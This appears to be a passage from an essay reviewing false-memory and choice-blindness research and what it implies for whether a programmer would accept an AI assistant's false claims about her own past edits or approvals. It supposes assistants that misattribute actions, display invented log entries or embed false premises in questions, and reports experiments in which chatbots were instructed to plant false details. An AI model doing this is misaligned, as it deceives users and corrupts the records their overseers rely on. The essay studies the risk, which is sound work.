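An attribution claim can closely resemble the missing word. The programmer's complaints about slow builds, her other edits to the settings file and an afternoon when the build timed out twice correspond to "bed", "rest" and "awake". Turning off the check fits all of these, whether or not she did it. An AI system that guesses what she did from records of her other work will probably make this kind of mistake, since it would have little reason to guess something unrelated. If so, the false claims she meets will be much more like missing words than like the unrelated words that students rejected 98% of the time.

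The comparison depends on how strongly her real work suggests the false claim. Each of Roediger and McDermott's lists had 12 or 15 words related to the same missing word. When people see only a single related word, the effect is small or absent. In one experiment they cite, people falsely recognized 20% of synonyms of earlier words and 17% of unrelated words. In another, by Hintzman, false recognition rose from about 8% when people had seen no words from a category to about 35% when they had seen five. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott found that even lists designed to cause false memories differed greatly in how many people they misled. A false claim about something the programmer dealt with once should therefore be easier to reject than one about a problem she worked on all spring.

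The error also occurs with whole sentences. Bransford and Franks gave people sentences about a rock that rolled down a mountain and crushed a hut, and a separate one saying that the hut was tiny. Later, people confidently recognised a sentence about the rock crushing the tiny hut, which they had never read. In a simpler version by Devitt and Foster, people studied words such as "snowman" and "sandcastle" and then saw "sandman". Younger adults accepted 47% of these recombined words, compared with 32% of entirely new ones. The claim about March would be such a recombination if its reason, but nothing else in it, came from another project.

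The programmer's case differs in two important ways, which may have opposite effects on her accuracy. She would have made the edit herself, whereas DRM participants only listened to words, and people tend to remember things they produced themselves better. But an assistant would also be telling her that its claim is true, while the test sheet gave participants no hint about which answer was right.

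### Can word lists tell us about real events?

Critics have long objected that a word list is nothing like a personal event. The dispute began over adults who reported recovering memories of childhood abuse. Ost and colleagues summarise both sides. Pezdek and Lam argued in 2007 that nobody had shown that the mechanisms behind DRM errors also apply to planting a memory of an entirely new event. Wade and colleagues replied that there was too little evidence to say the mechanisms differ.

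Roediger and McDermott had answered a related objection in their original paper. Their participants were students, practised at memorising, who knew a test was coming and took it within minutes. Roediger and McDermott argued that if people make such errors under these conditions, errors should be at least as easy to produce in ordinary life, where people try less hard to remember accurately. This is a good argument that the mechanism exists in healthy adults and needs no unusual circumstances. But we can't infer from it how often people misjudge their own work, because they chose lists that they knew would produce errors, whereas nobody selects a programmer's past edits to mislead her. The 84% rate comes from those lists, and the share of false claims about real work that people accept could be far lower.

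Another way to test the connection is to check whether people who make many DRM errors also make many errors of other kinds. Ost and colleagues showed 120 students a silent two-minute film of a jewellery robbery and then gave them misleading details about it, either in a written statement or through an actor who posed as another participant. The 30 correlations they calculated between accepting these details and performance on the DRM test averaged −.01. Their measures were only moderately reliable, which they estimated would shrink any true correlation to 50–60% of its size. They would probably have detected a true correlation of about .4, but could easily have missed one of .2.

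Devitt and Foster obtained nearly the same result with 151 younger and 151 older adults (−.01 and −.03). They did find a correlation of .39 between DRM errors and acceptance of recombined words among the younger adults, but it disappeared when they subtracted each person's false alarms to new words. The correlation apparently reflected a readiness to say yes on both tests. Similarly, Ost and colleagues mention that people who said yes readily on the DRM test were more likely to form false memories of childhood events, but people who accepted more missing words were not.

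Devitt and Foster do, however, list three studies with weak positive correlations between DRM errors and misinformation errors, averaging .13. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* reports stronger ones, from .23 to .38 after controlling for age. In that experiment, the false details people were given about a video were related in meaning to what it had shown, whereas those for Devitt and Foster's film were mostly arbitrary substitutions, such as Pepsi for Coke. The two kinds of error may go together mainly when a suggestion fits the theme of the original event, which is the case that matters most for attribution claims, but one set of correlations is weak evidence for this.

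A low correlation also leaves open whether the same mechanism is at work. Nearly everyone makes DRM errors. In Devitt and Foster's online experiment, only two of the younger and two of the older adults accepted none of the eight missing words. Ost and colleagues point out that lists built to fool people may hide differences in how well people monitor their memories. So despite the low correlations, gist or activation might still lead the programmer to accept a false claim about March. But the correlations suggest that her DRM score would help little in deciding whether to believe her, and that knowing how readily she says yes to things that never happened might be more useful.

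## Experiments that show people altered versions of their own answers

Since 2005, psychologists have run laboratory experiments in which they secretly change something a participant chose or wrote, show it back as the participant's own, and ask for an explanation. They call a participant's failure to notice the change choice blindness. A false attribution claim similarly presents the wrong answer as the person's own. In the word-list experiments, by contrast, nobody told participants that they had heard a word that was missing from the list.

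### The original experiment and similar ones

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first such experiment in 2005. They showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down, pushed the chosen one across the table and asked participants to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the photograph they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and had still not reported 70% of them by the end. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) puts the overall detection rate at 26%, which would mean that 74% went undetected. Some participants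 gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

The effect extends beyond faces. In one supermarket experiment, two thirds of the shoppers failed to notice that the jam they were praising was the one they had just turned down. In another, passers-by in a park rated how far they agreed with moral and political statements. The researchers then reversed some of the statements while keeping the ratings, and people missed more than half of the reversals.

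*Aligning to Illusions* applied the method to choices between AI responses. Each participant compared 20 pairs, four of which were swapped. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. After choosing, they saw only the response presented as their choice, so they could notice a swap only by remembering what they had read moments earlier.

People can easily revise a preference between two strangers' faces or two short texts, and someone shown the option they didn't choose may decide that it is fine too. Experiments in which people report facts are closer to the programmer's case, because whether she turned the check off is a fact.

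### Altered answers about a film

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, altered answers that could be right or wrong. Their 54 volunteers, mostly students at Lund University, watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping. They then marked their agreement with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses", on a line running from "Disagree" through "Uncertain" to "Agree". While a participant worked on the second sheet, an experimenter peeled a sticker off the first, uncovering unmarked lines, and forged the participant's marks on them with one answer changed. By the end, each participant had three altered answers, and the changes averaged 56 mm on a 96 mm line.

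A second experimenter went through ten of the statements with each participant, reading out the answer on the sheet and asking the participant to justify it. Participants corrected 61% of the 161 alterations and accepted the other 39%, and 72% of participants accepted at least one. Those who made corrections usually blamed themselves. One apologised for being "sloppy", and others thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line. Only three people said during the discussion that an answer wasn't theirs, and five more voiced suspicion when questioned at the end.

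Participants then answered a new set of questions about the film. Where they had accepted an alteration, 70% of their answers differed from their original ones, compared with 19% for unaltered statements. These changes were nearly always in the direction of the alteration. The alterations also slightly influenced people who rejected them. When participants corrected an altered mark, 64% of the corrections fell on the side of their original mark where the altered one had been placed, although the average shift was only 8 mm.

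The 70% figure is weaker evidence of changed memories than it might seem. Stille and colleagues counted a move from "no" to "don't know" as a change in the direction of the alteration. Participants also answered the new questions straight after defending the false answers aloud, so some may have wanted to stay consistent. Stille and colleagues reply that all but three participants had been willing to correct at least one answer. People also probably accepted alterations more often where their memory was weak, and those answers might have changed more than others even without being altered.

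The main comparison left out two ambiguous statements, one of which was "The older man jumps into the car and drives away". Participants who had disagreed with it and then found a mark in the middle of the line typically reinterpreted the statement to fit. One explained that the man did jump in but wasn't the one driving. A vague attribution claim, such as "you wanted a simpler build", would be easy to accept in the same way, because the programmer can usually find some sense in which it is true.

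### Altered witness reports

Police sometimes show witnesses their earlier statements, which may contain errors or deliberate alterations. Scientific American's *Do You Suffer from Memory Blindness?* reports that police altered 164 statements about the Hillsborough football stadium disaster. In the first of two experiments on altered reports that Cochran and colleagues published in 2016, 186 students watched a slideshow of someone stealing a woman's wallet, then answered questions about details such as the colour of the thief's jacket. After 15 minutes they reviewed their answers, three of which the researchers had changed. After another 15 minutes they answered the questions again. The answers that the researchers had altered changed more than the others, and moved towards the altered versions. Stille and colleagues object that the experiment's measure of who noticed the alterations was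 too loose to show whether this happened only to students who missed them.

*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015), a thesis that appears to report the same experiment, also compares the half of the students who were told they were reviewing their own answers with the half who were told the answers came from another participant. Both groups' later answers shifted towards the alterations, but the shift was larger among those who thought they were reading someone else's answers. Cochran had predicted this, because only people who think they are reading their own answers can notice that they never gave them. An assistant's false claim about what the programmer did may therefore mislead her less than a false claim about what a colleague saw or did, at least while she still remembers her own part.

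In the second experiment, 379 people watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of a six-person photo line-up. The researchers later asked them to describe how they had made their choice, but showed some of them a different face from the one they had picked. Over half of these people didn't notice. When they saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the swap changed their pick, compared with 13% of those who had noticed it. Stille and colleagues report that 57% of the changes were to the false face. Scientific American's account wrongly implies that all of them were. If people had switched at random among the other five faces, a fifth of the changes would have been to the false one. About 31% of the people who missed the swap therefore ended up picking the false face.

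Witnesses who were unsure from the start were probably more likely both to miss the swap and to change their minds, which would exaggerate the difference between 54% and 13%. A fairer comparison includes everyone who saw a false face, whether or not they noticed. Of these witnesses, 35% changed their pick, which was still significantly more than in the control group.

Cochran and colleagues also discuss a real case. In 2003, somebody shot Sheryl Hilde and her husband while they were camping, and he died. She twice failed to pick Samuel Lawson out of a line-up. Between the two line-ups, while she was in hospital and unable to speak, police led her through a series of questions until she indicated that he was the shooter. She later had no memory of that interview, but after reviewing her answers she came to believe them, and at the trial she said she "always knew it was him". The court saw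 her certainty but not how it had developed, and convicted Lawson. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014. One case can't establish what changed her memory, but her answers may have been recorded correctly and still have reflected the questions more than her memory. A conversation log in which the programmer once answered "yes" to an assistant's guess would have the same weakness.

### Taking one's own argument for someone else's

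People can also fail to recognise what they produced themselves. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked 237 people in the United States to solve five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an argument for it. The participants then saw each problem again, along with their own answer and an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers attributed to them an answer they hadn't given and presented their real answer and argument as the other person's.

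When the researchers described this switch at the end, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Only 32% of them could identify the switched problem, and a guess would be right 20% of the time, so far fewer than 53% may have noticed. Among the people who said they hadn't noticed, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer falsely credited to them. In a second experiment with 174 people, 46% said they had noticed, and 58% of the rest rejected their own argument.

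Trouche and colleagues wanted to show that people judge arguments more strictly when they think someone else wrote them. The participants judged fairly well, rejecting 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones in the first experiment. But between a quarter and a third of all participants failed to recognise an argument they had written minutes earlier, and then sided against it. The generation effect, people's better memory for what they produce themselves, didn't prevent this. Short arguments about the same logic problem probably look much alike whoever writes them, so people should do better with a long document in their own style. Still, if an assistant tells the programmer that a colleague wrote a justification, her failure to object is weak evidence that she didn't write it herself.

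### Evidence that people keep their original answer in mind

Other experiments suggest that people who accept an altered answer often still know what they originally said. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate the likeability of 20 women's faces on a ten-point scale, then moved three of the ratings by three points before asking for reasons. The abstract reports that participants missed nearly 41% of the alterations, but the detailed results show that they detected 107 of 264, or 41%, and so missed about 59%.

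After some questionnaires, the researchers revealed that they had altered some of the ratings and asked participants to recall the originals. Participants gave the altered rating less than 3% of the time and came within one point of their original rating 85% of the time. They recalled the exact original for 43% of the alterations they had missed and 52% of those they had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. Their answers drifted slightly towards the altered ratings, with an average error of about half a point, compared with a quarter of a point for unaltered ratings.

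This is very different from the 70% in the film experiment. The difference in measures may explain part of the gap, since a person who sees a face again can give it nearly the same rating without remembering the first one. I suspect the warning also mattered.

Before asking participants what they remembered, Sagana and colleagues told them that some of their ratings were false. The people who had watched the film got no such warning. This may explain the difference in results, but that is a guess because no experiment has varied only the warning.

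People also notice most changes to answers about their own misconduct. In a 2013 study, participants reported how often they had done things like cheating in an exam or shoplifting. The researchers then moved two of the answers by two steps on a four-point scale, turning "never" into "sometimes". Stille and colleagues report that participants missed 10% of these changes. Cochran and colleagues put the figure at about 15%, and at 36% when participants saw the altered answers a week later. People can check such an answer by remembering what they wrote or by knowing whether they did what it describes.

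Results for line-ups vary widely. In a field study, passers-by chatted with two strangers and later picked them out of photographs. When researchers swapped a chosen photograph for one of someone else, 41% of participants didn't notice. When the same research group used filmed crimes in the laboratory, between 0% and 6% missed the swap. A day later, only two of 37 people changed their pick, and neither chose the false face. Scientific American mentions a Maastricht study from the same year, possibly the same study, in which witnesses missed more swaps after 48 hours.

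Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran two experiments before Argentina's presidential run-off in 2015. On the streets of Buenos Aires, magicians altered 56 people's answers about political issues, and people missed 60% of the alterations they discussed. In the online version, nearly 2,500 people each saw two altered and two untouched answers, rated their confidence in each, and said whether they wanted to change it. They left 55% of the altered answers as they were. Their confidence in those answers averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for untouched answers of similar strength. With so many participants, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to show whether any one answer was altered. Neither experiment measurably changed how people intended to vote, although an earlier one in Sweden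 had.

In the online experiment, participants requested changes to about 7% of the unaltered answers. If leaving an answer alone counts as accepting it, they accepted 93% of the true answers (the hit rate) and 55% of the false ones (the false-alarm rate), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.35. This is far better than the students' sensitivity in Roediger and McDermott's first word-list experiment, which was below 0.1 for telling missing words from real ones, but people would still accept more than half of the false claims.

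### Noticing without saying so

Many people in choice blindness experiments may notice the change and keep quiet, which is the most serious recent challenge to the effect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs 30 times. On eight of these trials, a computer showed them the photograph they had rejected as if it were their choice. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers explained what they had done and asked participants to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet. Participants marked 83% of the swapped pairs they hadn't reported, but only about 3% of the pairs that hadn't been swapped. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened during the swaps they didn't report.

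Ten of the 41 never mentioned the swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Most people who reported only some swaps had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. In a second experiment, with black-and-white faces, 23 participants later identified 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, so genuine failures to notice seem more common when the material is hard to remember. The sheet may also overestimate what people noticed at the time. Someone who knows about the swaps and sees both photographs can remember which one she explained, realise she prefers the other, and work out that the photographs were swapped.

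A programmer who notices that an assistant's attribution claim is wrong may not object, because she assumes that she has misremembered or that correcting the assistant isn't worth the trouble. Whoever relies on her answer then can't distinguish her from someone who noticed nothing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, nine people didn't object to any of the swaps but described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Asking people directly whether a claim is true should reveal some of what they noticed but didn't mention.

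### Invented reasons

If a colleague doubts the programmer's "yes" and asks why she turned the check off, these experiments give little support for taking a good explanation as a sign that she remembers. One participant in *Aligning to Illusions* chose a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other participants didn't object to the swap but gave justifications that matched the response they had really chosen, and some justifications were too vague to match either. Justifications after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that Johansson and colleagues likewise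 found no significant differences in content between explanations of real and false choices of faces.

People may not believe the reasons they give. Ten participants never mentioned a swap to Grassi and colleagues. All ten said they had noticed the false outcomes, but eight of them also said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen.

People's memory of their reasons also changes to fit what they believe they chose. Mather, Shafir and Johnson had shown that people credit more good features to the option they picked. In 2007, Henkel and Mather tested whether a false reminder would have the same effect, in an experiment that Cochran describes. Participants chose between pairs of options, such as two cars that each had good and bad features. A week later, the researchers told them which option they had chosen, sometimes falsely, and asked which features belonged to which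 option. Participants credited more good features to the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had not chosen it, and did the same with features that had belonged to neither option.

If an assistant falsely tells the programmer that she chose a certain database, it therefore would not have to supply a reason. She might remember the database as having more advantages than it had, and take those advantages as her reasons for choosing it. Her account could then look like independent support for the claim, even though the claim had produced it.

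It is unclear how long such changes last. When Johansson and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again in the same session, participants repeated 93% of the choices that had not been swapped but only 57% of those that had. Taya and colleagues found a similar shift in attractiveness ratings on the day of the experiment, but it was gone among the 25 people who rated the faces again about two weeks later. But in a study of psychological symptoms, people who had accepted exaggerated versions of their own ratings still rated those symptoms as worse after a week.

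### What helps people notice

The share of alterations that people miss ranges from almost none to about nine in ten. The table gives the share that participants didn't report or correct when they saw the altered answer.

| What the researchers altered | Share missed | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice between two AI responses | 91% | *Aligning to Illusions* |
| Choice between two classroom chairs (ages 11–16) | about 90% | Sauerland and colleagues |
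| Choice between two faces, 2005 | 87% | Sauerland and colleagues |
| Choice between two faces, Singapore | 83% | Taya and colleagues |
| Likeability rating of a face | 59% | Sagana and colleagues |
| Political opinion | 55–60% | Rieznik and colleagues |
| Choice between two colour photographs | 44% | Grassi and colleagues |
| Stranger picked from a line-up, field study | 41% | Stille and colleagues |
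| Statement about a film | 39% | Stille and colleagues |
| Own rule-breaking, a week later | 36% | Cochran and colleagues |
| Own rule-breaking, same session | 10–15% | Stille and colleagues; Cochran and colleagues |
| Culprit picked from a line-up, filmed crime | 0–6% | Stille and colleagues |

People seem to do worst with preferences they have just formed between unfamiliar things, and better when they have other knowledge to check the answer against. These studies differ in too many ways for their order to be strong evidence of this, and comparisons within single experiments are more informative.

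People are better at noticing altered answers when they were certain of the original. In the online experiment in Argentina, people caught only about a quarter of the alterations to opinions they held weakly, but well over half of those to their strongest opinions. They were also better at rejecting changes to beliefs central to their politics. Government supporters rarely accepted changes to their views on social programmes, and opposition supporters rarely accepted changes to theirs on corruption. Grassi and colleagues also found that people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. A programmer who argued for a decision in three meetings is therefore much better able to reject a false claim about it than one who changed a setting without much thought.

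Larger changes are easier to catch. In the film experiment, the alterations that people corrected had moved their mark by an average of 60 mm, compared with 49 mm for those they accepted. Results on the similarity of the two options are mixed. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported fewer swaps when the two faces were equally attractive, but that similarity made no difference with colour photographs. It also made no difference with the school furniture that Sauerland and colleagues used. Emotional content may matter too. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of those between sad ones.

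Raising the stakes has had little effect on how many swaps people notice. Sauerland and colleagues told some pupils that their headmaster would use their choices to buy new furniture. These pupils noticed 11% of the swaps, and the others noticed 10%. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance in a raffle for €50 vouchers, which also had no measurable effect. So telling people that an answer is important may not make them much better at checking it if they had no firm view when they gave it.

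Noticing one swap makes people more likely to notice the next. Taya and colleagues found that having noticed an earlier swap was by far the best predictor of detection, although seven of the 12 people who caught a swap still missed a later one. If the same is true of attribution claims, an assistant that makes an obvious mistake early may be safer to work with than one whose first false claim comes after months of correct ones.

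### Forgetting, inattention or trust

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Sagana and colleagues found that people missed alterations to ratings they could still recall. They conclude that impaired memory is not *sufficient* for choice blindness, but their results more directly suggest that it isn't necessary. Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, though, and in the study of rule-breaking, a week's delay at least doubled the share of changes that people missed. A programmer may face a claim about something she did months ago. Even if she checks the claim carefully, she could fail to object because she has forgotten what she did.

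Many participants apparently did not compare the answer in front of them with what they remembered. That would explain why they recalled their ratings well once they knew that some were false, and why detecting one alteration led them to detect others. It would also explain why they caught large alterations more often, since these are noticeable without a deliberate check.

Participants trusted the record, so they had little reason to check it. This trust seems to be different from wanting to please the experimenter. In Argentina, people missed about as many alterations online as they did face to face. Sauerland and colleagues found no link between detection and a questionnaire measure of the need for approval. Trouche and colleagues told some participants that they would be paid whatever they said, and 48% of them reported the switch, compared with 44% of the others. When people noticed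 that something was wrong, they tended to suspect their own reading, marking or typing before they suspected the record. Stille and colleagues think that participants in the rule-breaking study noticed more partly because the experimenter had taken their questionnaires out of the room for ten minutes, which gave them a reason to doubt what came back.

These participants had no reason to check a sheet that never left the table. Most programmers know that AI assistants make mistakes, so they do have a reason to check and may accept fewer false claims. But if an assistant links its claim to a change recorded under a programmer's name in the version history, she might trust the claim as participants trusted their own marks, even if an agent had made the change from her account.

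## Experiments that tell people they did things they did not do

In choice blindness experiments, people make a real choice or give a real answer, which the researchers then change. In other experiments, researchers have told people that they did things they never did or experienced events that never happened to them. These experiments more closely resemble an assistant telling a programmer "you approved this" when nobody asked for her approval. If she says "yes", she could be going along with the claim, believing it, or remembering the act, and these experiments show how often people do one without the others.

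### Accused of crashing a computer

Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, gave people a reaction-time task on a computer, at either a fast or a slow pace, and warned them not to press the ALT key because this would make the computer crash. They had set it to crash anyway, and when it did, they accused each participant of pressing the key. All the participants were innocent and at first denied it. A woman secretly working with the researchers then said either that she had seen the participant hit the key or that she hadn't.

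Everyone who worked fast and heard the false witness signed a confession. Later, 65% of this group told someone else that they had pressed the key by mistake, which Kassin and Kiechel took as a sign that they believed it. People in this group were also more likely to invent details of how it happened than people who worked slowly and heard no witness.

Pace probably matters because someone typing fast remembers little about individual key presses, so she has no good reason to think she would have noticed a wrong one. A programmer who accepts an agent's proposals with one keystroke, dozens of times an afternoon, is in a similar position.

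### Doctored video of the person's own act

Kassin and Kiechel's participants saw the computer crash, so they knew that something had gone wrong, but nothing went wrong in the experiments that Nash and Wade ran at the University of Warwick and reported in *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (2008). Thirty students were filmed betting fake money on quiz questions. They took money from a "bank" after a right answer and returned money after a wrong one. For half of the students, the researchers then edited a clip to change a green tick on the monitor to a red cross, so that the student seemed to take money after a wrong answer.

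When the students came back two or three hours later, an experimenter told them all that the video showed them taking money they should have returned. Half of them also watched the false clip. The experimenter asked them to sign a confession, which would cost them their £6 payment. If they refused, the experimenter asked again. In the waiting room, a woman posing as another participant got them talking about what had happened and secretly recorded the conversation. Two raters used the transcripts to judge what each student believed. In a second experiment, an experimenter accused 30 new students of making three such mistakes, which a separate group of volunteers had rated as much less plausible than one.

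| Accusation and evidence | Signed | Believed it fully | Believed it partly | Invented details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mistake, told about a video | 100% | 60% | 7% | 0% |
| One mistake, shown the video | 100% | 67% | 33% | 7% |
| Three mistakes, told about a video | 93% | 13% | 47% | 0% |
| Three mistakes, shown the video | 93% | 73% | 13% | 13% |

Nearly everyone signed, so a signature was a poor guide to what a student believed. When the accusation was less plausible, far fewer of the students who had only heard about the video believed it, but those who had watched the video believed it about as often as before. An assistant that writes "the log shows you approved this" does what the experimenter did by mentioning a video. If it also displays an invented log entry, the programmer may accept even a claim she would otherwise find hard to believe.

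Each row covers only 15 students, so the percentages are rough. In the second experiment, Nash and Wade replaced four students who had become suspicious, which probably raised the rates somewhat. They mentioned evidence to every student they accused, so the experiments can't show how much the evidence added. However, many of the students who only heard about the video said they wouldn't have believed the accusation without it.

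Few students invented details, and some believed the accusation without remembering anything. When the woman in the waiting room asked one student whether they remembered making the mistake, the student replied, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear".

### Believing that something happened and remembering it

Studies of implanted childhood memories have examined this difference most closely. Researchers tell an adult that a relative has described several events from the adult's childhood, but the researchers invented one of the events, such as a hot-air balloon ride or a spilled punch bowl at a wedding. They encourage the person to recall the invented event over two or three interviews, usually within a week. In the best-known version, by Loftus and Pickrell, the invented event was getting lost in a shopping mall.

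The share of healthy young adults who formed a false memory has ranged from 0% to 65% across studies, partly because research teams defined a false memory differently. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, therefore collected the transcripts of 423 final interviews and had trained raters classify them by the same rules. Raters counted a report as a memory only if it showed at least moderate acceptance of the event, contained mental images and added details that the researchers had not suggested, so a participant's saying "I remember" was not enough.

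By these rules, 30.4% of the participants had a false memory. Another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not seem to remember it, so just over half came to believe the suggestion at least partly. About 10% described the event vividly but said in the end that they had no memory of it, and the remaining 36% showed no sign of accepting it.

Certain kinds of suggestion worked better than others:

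- When the story included personal details, such as the name of a real teacher, 39.6% formed a false memory, compared with 24.0% when it did not.
- When the researchers asked people to imagine the event, 37.3% did, compared with 19.0%.
- When people saw a doctored photograph of the event, only 25.9% did, compared with 33.6% of those who saw none, possibly because a photograph leaves less to the imagination.

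When participants were given personal details and asked to imagine the event, but were shown no photograph, 46.1% formed a false memory and about 70% at least accepted that the event had happened. These comparisons are mostly between studies that also differed in other ways. An assistant that stores facts about a person's projects could easily include personal details in a false claim, but it would rarely ask her to picture the event.

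The results with photographs seem to conflict with those from the doctored video, which made people more likely to accept the accusation. But Nash and Wade mainly measured belief, and the evidence that best convinces people that something happened may not be the best at making them remember it.

People can strongly believe that an event happened without remembering it. Two of the eight studies asked people to rate how firmly they believed the event had happened, and 28% chose the top of the scale. In this sample of 116, the average rating was not detectably higher among people who had formed a false memory than among the rest. Scoboria and colleagues also cite evidence, from suggestions about childhood experiences with food, that people change their behaviour once they believe an event happened, whether or not they remember it. A programmer who believes she approved a change, without remembering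 it, may likewise take the blame and stop looking for the person who did.

Researchers still disagree about how common implanted memories are. Brewin and Andrews reviewed much of the same research and concluded that the rate is no higher than 15%. Scoboria and colleagues reply that this average ignores the factors that raise or lower the rate, and that no single figure applies to every situation. Their own 30% is also an average. It includes groups in which the researchers expected few false memories, but excludes unpublished studies and four older studies that had an average rate of 39.5% and whose transcripts no longer exist.

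Szojka (2025), in *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind*, warns that researchers can inflate the rate of false memories by counting people who only believe what the experimenter told them. She also distinguishes a wholly false event from a wrong detail in a true memory. An AI's false claim about a person's approval can involve either error, because the person may never have given the approval or may have given it for a different reason.

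### The dispute over memories of committing a crime

In 2015, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 21 of 30 young adults (70%) had formed "rich false memories" of committing a crime as teenagers after interviewers suggested they had done so. To meet the criteria, participants had to, among other things, give at least ten details of their own and say afterwards that they had believed the crime really happened.

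In a 2018 study by Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek, new raters coded the same transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, they also found that 70% of the group had false memories. But under an older scheme that separates memories from beliefs, only 30% had false memories, and another 43% described images of the crime without seeming to remember it. Under the rules of Scoboria and colleagues, the figures for these two categories were 26% and 43%. Wade and her colleagues then showed some of the transcripts to more than 300 members of the public, who were fairly confident that people in the first category were remembering something but doubted that people in the second were.

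Shaw replied that she had deliberately classified the transcripts differently and that laypeople may be bad at recognising false memories. According to The Psychologist, she also argued that under every accepted classification scheme, many participants count as having come to believe in a crime that never happened.

The critics' figures are the better estimate of how many people *remembered* a crime, because they fit the rest of the literature. But the 70% also matters for attribution claims, because a colleague who only asks "did you approve this?" would probably hear "yes" both from people who remember doing so and from people who only believe they did. Asking for details might not help much, since most of the people who believed without remembering had also given at least ten details. It would be better to ask the programmer whether she remembers approving the change or has concluded that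 she must have.

### False suggestions from chatbots

In all of these experiments, the false claim came from a person. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) instead used a chatbot running on GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. Two hundred people, in four groups of 50, watched a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. One group then went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, one group in an online survey, one from a chatbot with a fixed script, and one from the GPT-4 chatbot.

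Five of the questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The GPT-4 chatbot also commented on each answer, and it was instructed to treat the false answers to these five questions as correct. When one participant said there was a camera, the chatbot confirmed this and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. The table gives the share of the five false details that people accepted in the memory test.

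| What people did before the test | Same day | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot misled people about as much as the survey did, and the difference could be due to chance. The chat format may therefore matter less than the comments, which only the GPT-4 chatbot made. A week later, the difference between the GPT-4 group and the group that had answered no questions had shrunk from 26 percentage points to 16, because the group that had answered no questions made more errors. That group had seen the false details in the first memory test, which may explain part of the increase.

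Chan and colleagues also report that people who had used the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had answered no questions. But every accepted false detail scored at least 1 on their confidence scale, and the group that answered no questions averaged 0.475, so the averages must include zeros from people who accepted nothing. Part of the difference in confidence probably comes from a difference in how many false details people accepted.

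*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that slipped small falsehoods into a conversation. The experiment gave 180 people an article. Some then did nothing more, some read an honest or a misleading summary, and the rest discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that people also became less confident in their correct memories. It notes that the experiment tested them immediately, on material with no personal relevance to them.

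Both experiments used chatbots designed to mislead people, so they measured how people react to false claims, not how often AI systems make them. The study of conversations about an article appeared in March 2025, so its chatbot also predates today's models. Newer models might make fewer false claims but express them more convincingly.

MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which people looked at images and later saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited versions of them. They reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the unedited images again.

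In the robbery experiment, the researchers hid the falsehoods in questions about something else. An assistant could do the same by asking, "Since you approved the new settings in March, shall I use them here too?" The programmer would think about whether to use the settings, and might say yes without considering whether she had approved them.

### Doubting one's own memory

One participant in the robbery experiment told the chatbot, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." None of the robbers had one. The chatbot replied that this did "not coincide with the records we have", but that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. In the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo.

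This looks like memory distrust, in which people doubt their own memory enough to rely on an outside source for what they saw or did. Nash and Wade use a model by the psychologists Mazzoni, Kirsch and Loftus to explain how it could arise. Someone may reject a false claim about herself because she thinks she would remember the event. But if something convinces her that her memory is unreliable, the missing memory no longer counts against the claim, and she looks for other evidence. The Warwick students' only other evidence was the false video, and the experimenter had given them both the video and the reason to doubt their memory.

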